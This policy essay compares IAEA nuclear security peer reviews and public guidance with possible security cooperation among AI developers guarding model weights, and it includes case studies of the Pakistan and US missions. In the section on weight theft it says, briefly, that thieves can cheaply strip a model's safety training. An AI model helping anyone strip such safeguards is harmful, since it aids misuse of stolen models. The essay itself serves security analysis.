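# Nuclear security peer review and best-practice exchange as models for security cooperation among AI developers

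## What do nuclear security and model-weight security each try to prevent?

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material and the facilities that hold it. No international inspectorate enforces it. States and plant operators help one another, mostly by choice. They invite foreign experts to review their protection, write common guidance, share methods at professional meetings and run programmes that teach staff to take security seriously. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also need to prevent theft, above all of their model weights, which are files that an intruder could copy and then use without the company's consent. How much these companies can borrow from nuclear practice depends first on how similar the two problems are.

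### Security, safety and safeguards

Nuclear safety aims to prevent accidents, such as those caused by a failed pump, an operator's mistake, or the earthquake and tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. Because nobody causes these accidents on purpose, an engineer can publish the cause of a failure without helping an enemy. Nuclear security aims to stop people who intend harm and can read what defenders publish. The two aims sometimes conflict. For example, safety staff want a door to open easily in a fire, while security staff want it to stay shut against an intruder. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear technology, reports in its *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) that governments have asked it for guidance on this overlap.

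Safeguards address a different risk, that the state itself will divert nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA checks that they do not move material from civil programmes into bombs. Operators record how much material they hold and where it moves. Inspectors visit to count and measure it again, and cameras and automatic counters run between visits. If the figures do not fit, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains, the agency normally asks the state for clarification first, and can then seek a recount or more access than usual. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also mentions environmental sampling and satellite imagery, which can reveal activities that a state never declared. These checks do not measure how well the material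 is protected from theft, so a state could account for all its plutonium and still guard it poorly.

People who propose "an IAEA for AI" usually have the agency's safeguards in mind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the safeguards regime the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, and notes that international authority in the nuclear field covers verification and reporting, while each state remains responsible for physical protection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) traces the proposal to mid-2023, when its supporters included the UN Secretary-General, and sketches an agency that would monitor firms and computing facilities and might inspect them itself. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for an authority that could inspect systems and require audits. Accascina's *UN Approaching AI From Wrong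 Side* (2026) cites the IAEA's standing technical presence inside nuclear facilities as a precedent for AI laboratories.

This preference is understandable because these writers worry about what a developer might build or release, and they want an outsider to check. In weight theft, however, the developer is the victim, and an outsider given access may learn something that helps a thief. OpenAI's proposal combines the two concerns. International Business Times, in *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, quoted the full sentence, in which the new authority would also "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security". The IAEA has no comparable power over the security of nuclear sites.

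### What the law asks of states

The IAEA says that responsibility for nuclear security within a state rests entirely with that state. The agency coordinates, publishes guidance and helps governments that ask. It pays for much of this from a Nuclear Security Fund, which depends on voluntary contributions and had a budget allotment of €28 million in 2024. Besides sovereignty, there are practical reasons for leaving security to states. The guards, police and intelligence services that protect a site answer to a national government, and few governments want foreigners to know how their sites are protected.

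The main source of duties under international law is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979 and in force since 1987. Its protection standards apply to civil nuclear material in international transport, and they rise with the quantity and type of material. Two kilograms of plutonium are enough for the strictest category. Parties must also make theft of nuclear material a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and cooperate to recover stolen material. The original text left a large gap because its protection standards didn't cover material in a country's own reactors, stores and laboratories, where most of it spends most of its time.

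The 2005 Amendment closed much of that gap. It requires each party to maintain a system for protecting civil nuclear facilities and civil material in domestic use, storage and transport, now against sabotage as well as theft. Each party must have laws and regulations on physical protection and an authority to implement them. It must also apply twelve principles as far as is reasonable and practicable, including that protection should be based on a current assessment of the threat and that organisations should give priority to security culture. The Amendment took effect only in 2016. According to the IAEA, the Convention had 165 parties and the Amendment 137 by December 2024, so 28 parties had accepted only the older, narrower duties. Neither the Convention nor the Amendment covers material in military programmes.

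Neither text provides for an outside body to inspect sites and check whether their protection meets the standard. Parties inform the IAEA of the laws that implement the Convention, and they can meet to review how it is working.

### What a thief would gain from model weights

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and then uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights, a suitable computer and a description of the model's structure can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running the model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that such models read and write. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. Training data and research ideas matter too, but an engineer can carry an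 idea out in her head, whereas the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a defender can watch for unusually large transfers of data.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review whose advisory panel has members from more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that possible thieves of model weights range from amateur hackers to states. Employees could also steal them. A rival state or company could obtain the product of the developer's investment and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues, erase a lead that took years to build. A criminal or terrorist group would be more interested in a model without restrictions. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them, but a thief who runs the weights on their own machines escapes the monitoring and can cheaply remove the refusals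 by further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten adversarial examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training.

The harm from stolen weights depends on what the model can do and on what the thief could already get elsewhere. Some developers publish capable models for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal those. The case for protecting weights applies to models that developers have kept closed, particularly those more capable in biology or hacking than the public ones.

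### How strong is the protection?

A nuclear regulator normally starts from a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, and keeps it secret. RAND published a similar description for AI. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. They also sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should probably stop the corresponding class.

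| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND would add at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, encryption of weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
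| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Storage on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks for security teams, not as a complete standard. It also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which would need new hardware and probably help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since addressed that level, and cites American government standards for rooms that hold classified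 information and for electronic emissions that eavesdroppers can pick up. Protecting weights is difficult partly because so many components must be secure. *AI Security Priorities* warns that even advanced deployments that process the weights inside protected hardware depend on dozens of components, and that a compromise of any one can expose the weights.

Actual protection varies by company. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to securing weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, while others have made no public commitment. They add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that companies lack the classified threat intelligence available to governments. Commitments also state only what a company intends to do, so outsiders cannot tell from them what protections it has built.

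As of December 2025, no theft of weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, according to the same assessment. RAND's researchers point out that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, so thefts may have gone undetected. Weights have leaked by other routes. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

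Not all developers aim for the top of the scale, and some explain why. In framework passages reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends only level 2 for a model able to help with certain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because the people who would gain most from such help are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. That argument is open to doubt, since a capable thief might pass the weights to a less capable buyer. For a model that could automate much of AI research, Google DeepMind recommends level 4, but adds that the whole frontier field has to take this on. This second point bears directly on cooperation, because heavy security slows a company down and brings little public benefit if a rival with a similar model leaves its own weights exposed.

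### Whether cooperation binds, and whether anyone checks

Cooperation arrangements differ in whether they are binding and whether they are verified, two properties that are easy to confuse. An arrangement is binding if it creates a legal duty to take part or to follow the advice. It is verified if an outside body determines that the participants have done what they agreed to do, or that the protection works.

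Safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are binding and verified. The Convention on physical protection and its Amendment bind their parties, but nobody verifies compliance. Verification without a binding duty is rarer, and the clearest nuclear example comes from non-proliferation. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers described the limits on Iran's programme as voluntary measures, and IAEA inspectors nonetheless checked them on the ground and reported what they found. (The UN Security Council endorsed the deal, and lawyers have argued over how much legal force that gave it.)

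The International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which sends foreign experts to review a state's nuclear security at its request, is neither binding nor verified. Its teams examine real arrangements, and may visit facilities if the state agrees, but they only advise the host, which may ignore the advice. According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)* page, the agency treats the mission report as highly confidential, and any follow-up assistance also depends on a request. Outsiders receive no verdict. A state can therefore be frank with its reviewers at little political risk, though its neighbours have to take the result largely on trust.

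### Where the comparison strains

Two differences between plutonium and weights matter most for what defenders can safely tell one another. First, a thief can copy weights without removing them. Missing plutonium can be detected by an inventory, and recovering it undoes the theft. When weights are copied, the company may never learn that its protection failed, and nobody can confirm that the last stolen copy is gone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accordingly likens AI chips to uranium and places the protection of weights under information security, which makes a stolen model more like a stolen bomb design than like stolen metal. Second, much of the protection around weights is software that many firms use. A gap in one plant's fence usually endangers only that plant, whereas a flaw in a widely used program can expose many companies at once. Such flaws are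 not rare; RAND counted 21 high-severity ones over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic. A developer that finds one and warns its competitors may protect them all, but an attacker who gets the warning before they have repaired their systems learns a way into every one of them.

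## What happens during an IAEA physical protection review?

A state that invites foreign experts to look for weaknesses in its nuclear security takes a risk, because the experts leave knowing what they found. Much of the procedure of an IPPAS mission reduces that risk. The host government decides whether a mission takes place, agrees its scope with the IAEA, approves each team member, chooses which secrets to show, and controls who else may read the report. These powers make it easier for a government to accept a visit, but they also limit what anyone can conclude from one. Some commentators overlooked this limit when the IAEA completed its first mission to Pakistan in October 2026.

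### How the service grew

The IAEA started the service in 1995, and the first teams went to Bulgaria and Slovenia the following year. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) lists 63 missions in 40 countries, including 15 return visits. A team had also reviewed the agency's own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. The 100th mission went to Zambia in 2023 and the 112th to Pakistan, so missions have averaged about four a year since 2014. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) records five in the twelve months to June 2025.

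At first the teams concentrated on nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. During a mission to Ghana in 2007 they began to cover radioactive sources, which hospitals, mines and factories use and which a terrorist could spread with explosives. A 2011 mission to the United Kingdom was the first to review computer security. The service now has five modules:

- the national system of laws and authorities for nuclear material
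- nuclear facilities
- transport
- other radioactive material, such as medical and industrial sources
- information and computer security

A government picks the modules it wants. The IAEA recommends starting with the national review, but a country that has only radioactive sources can take the fourth module by itself, because that module also covers the relevant laws and transport. Rwanda's first mission reviewed the security of radioactive material and visited a power station that uses radioactive sources in its measuring instruments, according to an IAEA press release (2024). Nuclear Engineering International reported that a follow-up mission to Switzerland covered all five modules.

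The agency has been preparing a sixth module, on nuclear material accounting and control. Unlike safeguards, a security review would assess whether a plant's own records and controls would reveal that an employee had taken material. The IAEA announced this work in a 2023 brochure, and its *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) describes the module as still in development. The 2014 guidelines, which replaced a 1999 edition, still appear to be current.

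### From request to follow-up

The process from formal request to final report usually takes nine to twelve months. The table gives the IAEA's timing for each stage.

| Stage | Timing |
|---|---|
| Preparatory meeting in the host country | Three to four months before the mission |
| Host sends background documents in English | At least one month before the mission |
| Team briefing on arrival | A few hours to one day |
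| Mission, from opening meeting to exit meeting | Typically ten working days |
| Host comments on the draft report | Within four weeks of the exit meeting |
| Host receives the final report | About two months after the mission |
| Follow-up mission, if the host requests one | After three to five years in the 2014 guidelines, three to four in the 2023 brochure |

A government requests a review by sending a short letter to the IAEA's Division of Nuclear Security. The agency then appoints a staff member, the technical officer, to make the arrangements. It also selects a team leader, an experienced expert from a member state, with the host's consent. Both travel to the host country for a preparatory meeting with the regulator, other authorities and representatives of the facilities concerned. Together they settle which modules and sites the mission will cover, whom the team will interview, and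 how to handle notes and drafts.

The host then assembles its laws, regulations and facility descriptions, and translates the relevant parts into English. It needs to send only non-confidential material in advance. The IAEA also encourages hosts to answer the reviewers' likely questions themselves beforehand, or even carry out a full self-assessment. Officials may find some gaps this way before the reviewers arrive.

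Meanwhile the agency looks for experts in the subjects the chosen modules cover, such as nuclear law, guard forces or computer security, and tries to include people who know different national approaches. It sends their personal details to the host and officially invites them only after the host has confirmed the names, so a government can keep out experts from countries it distrusts. Once the team has formed, the host must treat all its members as equally trustworthy, so it cannot withhold documents from one member that it shows to the others.

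Every expert signs an IAEA confidentiality undertaking, and the host may ask them to sign its own declaration too. If the host sets no rules for the experts' field notes, the agency treats the notes as sensitive. Before the team leaves the country, the technical officer collects all sensitive papers and files and either destroys them or returns them to the host. Experts will still remember what they learned, so the host relies on the signed undertakings and its own choice of people to protect that information.

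The host opens the mission with a presentation on its nuclear programme and how it protects it. For the next two weeks the team reads documents, interviews officials and plant staff, and watches how people at the chosen sites carry out the rules. The IAEA considers the interviews possibly the most important part of the mission, and warns its experts not to turn them into interrogations. The host's staff can also learn from the interviews how other countries deal with a problem. At a site, the experts may look at protective equipment in use and, if the host agrees, watch an exercise of its plans for responding to an attack. The team meets every working day to compare findings, and members criticise one another's written notes before they agree on their advice.

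The report contains three kinds of finding. A *recommendation* is advice on an improvement the state should make. It must be based on the Convention on physical protection and its Amendment, the security provisions of the IAEA's code of conduct for radioactive sources, or the top two tiers of the agency's guidance. A *suggestion* is a proposal for a useful addition or a better way of doing something, based on international good practice or the more detailed tiers of guidance. A *good practice* is an arrangement that goes beyond what international obligations and IAEA recommendations require and that other states might want to imitate.

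If a country had no current assessment of who might attack its reactors, the team could recommend one, because the Amendment calls for protection based on such an assessment. If the country had an assessment but its intelligence service and its regulator rarely discussed it, the team might suggest regular meetings. A recommendation can thus concern something the state is already legally required to do, but it is still advice, and the team does not rule on whether the state has broken the treaty.

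The host can comment on the report twice before it is final. The team first goes through a working draft with the host's officials to correct misunderstandings and consider the wording, then hands over a revised draft at the exit meeting. After the host has sent its comments, the technical officer finalises the report in consultation with the team leader, so the IAEA decides the final wording. The host receives one copy and the agency keeps another, which only staff who need it may read. The agency will not give any part of the report to a third party without the host government's express permission.

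The host decides what to do next. It can act on the advice by itself or ask the IAEA or another country for help, for example with training, new legislation or better equipment at a site. It can also invite the agency back. A follow-up team includes as many of the original experts as possible, and at a minimum it reviews what the host has done about each recommendation and suggestion. It asks whether anyone has evaluated the changes, what difficulties came up, and which problems remain. The 2011 mission to Britain visited the Sellafield nuclear site and the port of Barrow, and according to Daily Energy Insider a team returned in February 2016 to review the response to its advice. Finland hosted missions in 2009, 2012 and 2022.

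### What a mission cannot establish

In its guidelines, the IAEA describes a mission as "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". Unlike a national inspector, an IPPAS team cannot demand entry to a plant or order its operator to repair a fence. An auditor checks an organisation against a fixed list of requirements, whereas IPPAS experts rely heavily on their own experience, though they also compare what they see with treaties and guidance, and the agency wants them to be critical. The guidelines contain many sample questions, which the agency offers as conversation starters rather than a checklist.

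The host also decides how much sensitive information to provide. The IAEA notes that a team with more information can evaluate security more thoroughly, but the agency cannot require the host to share more.

Outsiders would most like to know whether a site's protection would work, but a review may not be able to establish this. A site can stop intruders if it detects them early and its barriers then delay them for longer than the guards need to arrive. If the barriers hold for six minutes after the alarm and the guards take eight, the intruders have two minutes alone with the material. To judge whether the protection would work, a reviewer needs to know the delay, the response time and the attackers assumed in the site's design basis threat, which are some of the site's most closely guarded secrets. The IAEA acknowledges in its guidelines that a team may have neither the time nor the access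 to assess effectiveness.

The team therefore reviews how the host evaluates its own protection. It can ask whether a plant runs realistic exercises and what its managers do when an exercise goes badly. It can also check, without reading the design basis threat itself, that the authorities have a systematic way to produce and update it. This is useful because a site that tests itself well is more likely to find its own weaknesses. But the host may keep those weaknesses to itself, or nobody may have paid to fix them yet.

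Reviews are also limited in scope. The team normally sees only one or a few facilities, and the host knows which ones months in advance, so the team's observations may not hold for other sites or for an ordinary week. Any industry that copied this format would have the same limits. Its reviewers could tell a company how its security compares with good practice, but they could not certify that it would stop a particular attacker.

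### The Good Practices Database

Mission reports remain secret, so other countries cannot learn from them directly. In 2016 the IAEA set up the IPPAS Good Practices Database to share part of their content. The agency adds good practices that teams have observed during missions, but only with the host's permission. Only contacts designated by governments may use the database, which held more than 500 entries by May 2025.

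The database includes what impressed the reviewers but leaves out their recommendations, which show where a country's protection falls short. This omission protects the host countries but makes the database a poor guide to how common any weakness is.

In 2023 the IAEA published 100 of the entries in its brochure to mark the hundredth mission. Its staff edited them to remove sensitive information about particular host countries and to make the technical subjects easier for the public to understand. The resulting entries are mostly a sentence long and name neither the country nor the facility. Many concern organisation and staff habits:

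- One operator promptly disables the passes of people who are on sick leave, on long business trips or no longer under contract.
- Another gives police short instruction sheets for security incidents, so that officers need not search through long documents during an emergency.
- A facility rotates its security staff through different duties so that each of them learns several jobs.
- Every new employee at one site has to meet the security manager.
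- A facility handed out playing cards that showed 52 good practices, to encourage staff to report safety and security events.

A plant manager could adopt any of these practices quickly, and an attacker would learn little from reading them. Editing removes more of the useful detail from entries about physical defences. One states only that a designated guard monitors access to the vital area, the part of a plant where sabotage could cause a dangerous release of radiation. It doesn't describe how the guard does this or what happens if someone overpowers him. Another states only that yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore, "is subject to prudent management practices", which is too vague to be much use to an operator or a thief. The brochure also contains no measurements of how well the practices work. Experienced visitors admired them, which is useful evidence but weaker than a trial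 or a comparison between sites.

### Pakistan's first mission

Pakistan took at least two years to prepare for its mission. In September 2024 its nuclear regulator, the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority (PNRA), held a three-day workshop at which an IAEA official and experts from Lithuania and the United Kingdom explained how to prepare for a mission. The 26 participants included staff of the atomic energy commission, the foreign ministry and the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

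The mission ran from 28 September to 9 October 2026. Business Standard's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, describes a team of seven. Khammar Mrabit, a former head of Morocco's nuclear safety and security agency, led four experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia and two IAEA staff members. Pakistani experts also contributed to an IPPAS mission to China that year, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety, security at IAEA Board of Governors*.

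The team reviewed Pakistan's laws and regulations on nuclear security and visited one facility, the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP). KANUPP, the country's first nuclear power station, began operating in 1971 and shut down permanently in 2021, so the experts saw a reactor being dismantled and the store for its spent fuel. The published accounts mention no visit to any of the six other reactors that supply Pakistan's nuclear electricity.

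The IAEA's public statement was favourable and brief. The team found that Pakistan had established "a robust nuclear security regime" for nuclear material and facilities and was implementing it appropriately at the facility they visited. They also noted that Pakistan improves its arrangements through periodic reviews and trains security staff from other countries as well as its own. They made recommendations and suggestions and identified several good practices. ABC Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026) reports that the agency did not publish the content of the recommendations, so readers cannot tell whether the experts wanted small improvements to paperwork or repairs to a serious gap.

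Journalists and officials interpreted this short statement differently. Rediff, an Indian news site, introduced much the same agency text as Business Standard by claiming that the IAEA had affirmed Pakistan's "commitment to nuclear safety", although the team had reviewed security. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, based its headline on the same announcement but said that the IAEA had assessed Pakistan's nuclear security and was calling for it to be stronger. The mission did not cover Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which outside estimates put at around 170 warheads, and the IAEA's statement contains no information about how well the country guards them.

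NDTV's *Once Notorious 'Nuke Walmart', Pak Wins Nuclear Watchdog's Nod. India Wary* explained that the review was narrow and left out Pakistan's weapons programme. But an unnamed Indian expert quoted in the article described the mission as "inspections applying international standards of nuclear safety", which confuses a voluntary review with an inspection and security with safety. Rakesh Sood, formerly the Indian prime minister's special envoy for disarmament, said that Pakistan "needs such certificates". He was alluding to the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

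Sood meant this as a criticism, but the Pakistani regulator used the mission in much the same way. Its chairman, Zia Hussain Shah, said that the experts' insights "validate our robust physical protection measures", according to BolNews' *Pakistan's Nuclear Security*. He added that they gave Pakistan a baseline for further improvement, which is closer to what the IAEA offers. The agency's procedure makes this kind of overstatement easy because the favourable summary appears in a press release on the closing day, while the criticism goes into a confidential report that the host receives in final form about two months later. A government also has good reason to publicise the praise, since a better reputation is part of what it gains by letting foreigners in.

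### The mission to the United States

The 2024 mission to the United States was the 103rd overall and the country's second. In 2013, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil nuclear sites, invited the first team to a research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department of Energy hosted the second mission with its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The department chose a facility at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which helps design and maintain those weapons. The facility is used for critical experiments with nuclear assemblies and for safety training, so this mission did not review the protection of warheads either.

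The choice of Sandia was deliberate. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, told the team at the opening ceremony that many governments worry about exposing secrets. She said a mission to such a laboratory showed that a country could host reviewers without compromising security-related information (Hruby, 2024, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*). She spoke before the experts had begun their work, so she was expressing confidence rather than reporting a result. Still, the United States accepted a risk at Sandia that a government could avoid by showing its visitors only a remote research reactor.

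*Sandia participates in voluntary review of nuclear security*, published in Sandia Lab News, gives a rare account of a review from the host's side. About 70 employees spent around a year preparing. They worked through more than 130 points of self-assessment and produced over 160 slides for their managers to present. The host limited the risk of the review by controlling the visit closely. Most of the mission took place at the Department of Energy in Maryland, and only four of the nine team members travelled to Sandia, one of nearly 200 sites belonging to the department and the NNSA. Anita Romero, who worked on the project at Sandia, said that the staff had a short time to show the visitors "at a very broad level" how they protect nuclear material.

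The process took longer than the IAEA's usual nine to twelve months. The United States formally requested the mission in December 2022 and named the facility in February 2023. The mission ran from 26 February to 8 March 2024, and the final report followed in May, about 17 months after the request.

Kathleen Heppell-Masys of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited led the team, whose other members came from Argentina, Australia, the Czech Republic, Japan, Poland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the IAEA. None came from China or Russia, which had both supplied experts for Pakistan. The published accounts do not show whether either host government asked for or refused anyone, but such different teams are unsurprising when the host must approve every member.

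The public findings differed much less than the teams did. The IAEA (2024) announced that the United States had "a robust nuclear security regime" and that the experts had made recommendations and suggestions and identified good practices. Hruby also used the word "robust" for the outcome of the 2013 mission. The same adjective describes two countries with very different nuclear programmes, each based on a visit to a single facility. Readers cannot use it to rank the countries or to tell whether either has improved.

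American reporting also presented the advice as an endorsement. The IAEA wrote that other states might use the good practices the team had identified. The NNSA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service bilateral meeting with IAEA fosters confidence* (2024) described a robust regime "with several good practices" for other members to model. The trade publication ExchangeMonitor shortened the NNSA's account further in its headline, *IAEA director cites U.S. nuclear regime as model in IPPAS report* (2024). The headline presents the whole American system as the model and attributes that judgement to the IAEA's director, who had handed over the report at a ceremony in Vienna. To correct such an impression, a host could let the IAEA publish the report, or at least the recommendations that would do no harm if made public.

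## How does the IAEA write security guidance that anyone may read?

IPPAS reports are confidential, but anyone, including an attacker, can download the guidance that reviewers assess states against. The IAEA launched its Nuclear Security Series in 2006 and has since published more than 40 volumes. They explain what a state should protect and how it should decide on the protection. The IAEA can publish this guidance because each state makes those decisions itself and keeps the sensitive ones secret. This arrangement also keeps the guidance general, and changes are slow because governments must agree on every volume.

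### Four tiers

The volumes fall into four tiers, and the detail grows from the top tier to the bottom one.

| Tier | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | Set the aim of a state's nuclear security and its essential elements | No. 20, *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013) |
| Recommendations | Set out the measures that states should take | No. 13, on the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities (2011) |
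| Implementing Guides | Explain how states could carry out the recommendations | No. 10-G (Rev. 1), on threat assessment and design basis threats (2021) |
| Technical Guidance | Gives details on specific technical subjects | No. 40-T, a handbook on designing physical protection systems (2021) |

The guidance on threats shows how the tiers fit together. According to the Fundamentals, a state should consider its current assessment of internal and external threats when it allocates resources to security. No. 13 recommends that the state base its requirements for protecting material and facilities on that assessment or on a design basis threat. The implementing guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, explains in about forty pages who should collect the information, how to analyse it and how to turn it into a description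 of attackers. The handbook is for people who design systems to stop those attackers.

All four tiers are non-binding. The agency uses "should" to signal an international consensus that states need to take the recommended measure or an equivalent one. A country can therefore still follow the guidance if it adds guards instead of building a higher fence, provided the protection is equivalent.

The IAEA wrote the tiers out of order, publishing the first edition of the threat guide in 2009, the three Recommendations in 2011 and the Fundamentals in 2013. As a result, the volumes use some terms inconsistently, and the agency is now revising the top two tiers together to fix this.

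### From proposal to publication

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the work into 14 steps. An IAEA technical officer first writes a short proposal, called a document preparation profile, that explains why states need the volume, what it will cover and when it should appear. After an internal check, the profile goes to the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, which is open to all member states and had 71 members in 2024.

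If the committee approves the profile, the technical officer writes a draft with help from meetings of outside experts. The committee then decides whether the draft is ready to go to all the agency's member states, which normally have 120 days to comment. Each government is expected to consult interested organisations at home and send a single set of comments. The technical officer records in a table every comment and how the drafters dealt with it, and the committee checks the revised text before the agency edits and publishes it. Under the manual, Fundamentals and Recommendations must also go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, although according to a footnote this requirement still needs confirmation.

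Rival governments take part in this process. In *Understanding nuclear security guidance*, the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body that attends the committee, describes a four-day meeting with delegates from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. Iran commented on a recent draft about information security, according to a table compiled by the IAEA (2024). When another reviewer complained that the same draft gave too little advice on regulation, the drafters expanded it. Industry bodies can comment too, but if they disagree with a member state, the state's comment takes precedence.

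A government can also use the review to object to a passage that would help an attacker. The agency says its drafting process takes account of confidentiality and national security concerns. Because the text is written for publication, delegates can discuss it without revealing how they protect their own sites.

The minimum times in the manual add up to roughly two to three years, depending mainly on how long drafting takes. In practice, a guide can take longer. WNTI's *Nuclear Security Guidance Committee 16th Meeting* (2019) lists a technical guide on evaluating physical protection as already being drafted in November 2019. The guide came before the committee for final approval only in December 2023, according to WNTI's *IAEA Nuclear Security Guidance Committee (NSGC) Meeting 24* (2023).

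### From INFCIRC/225 to No. 13

The most influential volume began as a document much older than the Series. In 1972 a panel of experts convened by the IAEA's Director General wrote recommendations for protecting nuclear material. The agency expanded them in 1975 and issued them as INFCIRC/225, an "information circular", the format it uses to bring matters to the attention of all its members. The agency revised it in 1977, 1989 and 1993.

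The fourth revision, completed in 1999, introduced the design basis threat and added a chapter on sabotage, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series*. Earlier versions distinguished less clearly between preventing theft and preventing sabotage of a reactor.

By the early 2000s governments saw reasons to revise the guidance again. Terrorists who were ready to die had weakened the old assumption that intensely radioactive material protects itself by injuring anyone who handles it. The 2005 Amendment to the Convention on physical protection then widened states' legal duties. Experts began work on the fifth revision in July 2008. According to a Russian summary, *Рекомендации по физической ядерной безопасности* (2010), the draft of 18 March 2010 went to member states with a deadline of 11 August. The agency published the final text in January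 2011.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) is 57 pages long. It is both No. 13 in the Nuclear Security Series and INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. The agency intends to keep both labels in the next revision, presumably because so many laws and agreements cite the older INFCIRC label.

### How advice acquires legal force

No. 13 creates no duties by itself, but a government can create them by referring to it in a law or an agreement. Many states use INFCIRC/225 as the baseline for their national rules, according to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) for the next revision. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates rules on nuclear exports, also use it to define the "effective physical protection" they require for certain exports. A buyer that ignores the guidance therefore risks being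 refused reactor parts or fuel.

Governments also cite the text in bilateral agreements and in agreements under which the IAEA helps a country obtain nuclear equipment or fuel. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, points out that some of these agreements require a country to follow "all future revisions", while others name a particular revision. A country that agrees to follow all future revisions accepts duties that nobody has written yet, so it has a strong reason to read each new draft closely. If the agreement names a particular revision, the country's obligations can stay the same for decades while the guidance changes.

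Lackner reports that many regulators say their states follow the spirit of No. 13 but not necessarily its exact wording. This is most common in advanced nuclear states, whose rules often set the result an operator must achieve and leave the method open.

A public pledge is a weaker way to give the advice force. At the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, 35 states signed a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security. The Netherlands sent it to the IAEA that October for circulation as INFCIRC/869. The signatories promised to subscribe to the Fundamentals and to meet "the intent" of the Recommendations, according to WINS's *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*. They included the United States, France, Israel and Ukraine, but not Russia, China, India or Pakistan. Any IAEA member may join, and Jordan became the 36th subscriber in November 2015, according to the Nuclear Security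 Summit's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation (INFCIRC 869)*.

The American government argued that such commitments assure the public that nuclear material is secure. That claim seems too strong, because no outside body checks whether subscribers keep the promise, and the word "intent" leaves them room to interpret it. But the pledge gives critics at home and abroad a published text they can hold a government to.

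### A public method with secret results

The design basis threat shows most clearly how the IAEA can publish useful advice without exposing a site. The agency's guide sets out five steps:

1. The state decides which authorities and operators will do what.
2. The authorities collect intelligence and other information, discard what isn't credible, and assess who might attack.
3. They write a design basis threat, or a simpler representative threat statement for less dangerous material.
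4. The regulator uses the document to set requirements, and operators design their protection to meet them.
5. The authorities review the document regularly and after security incidents.

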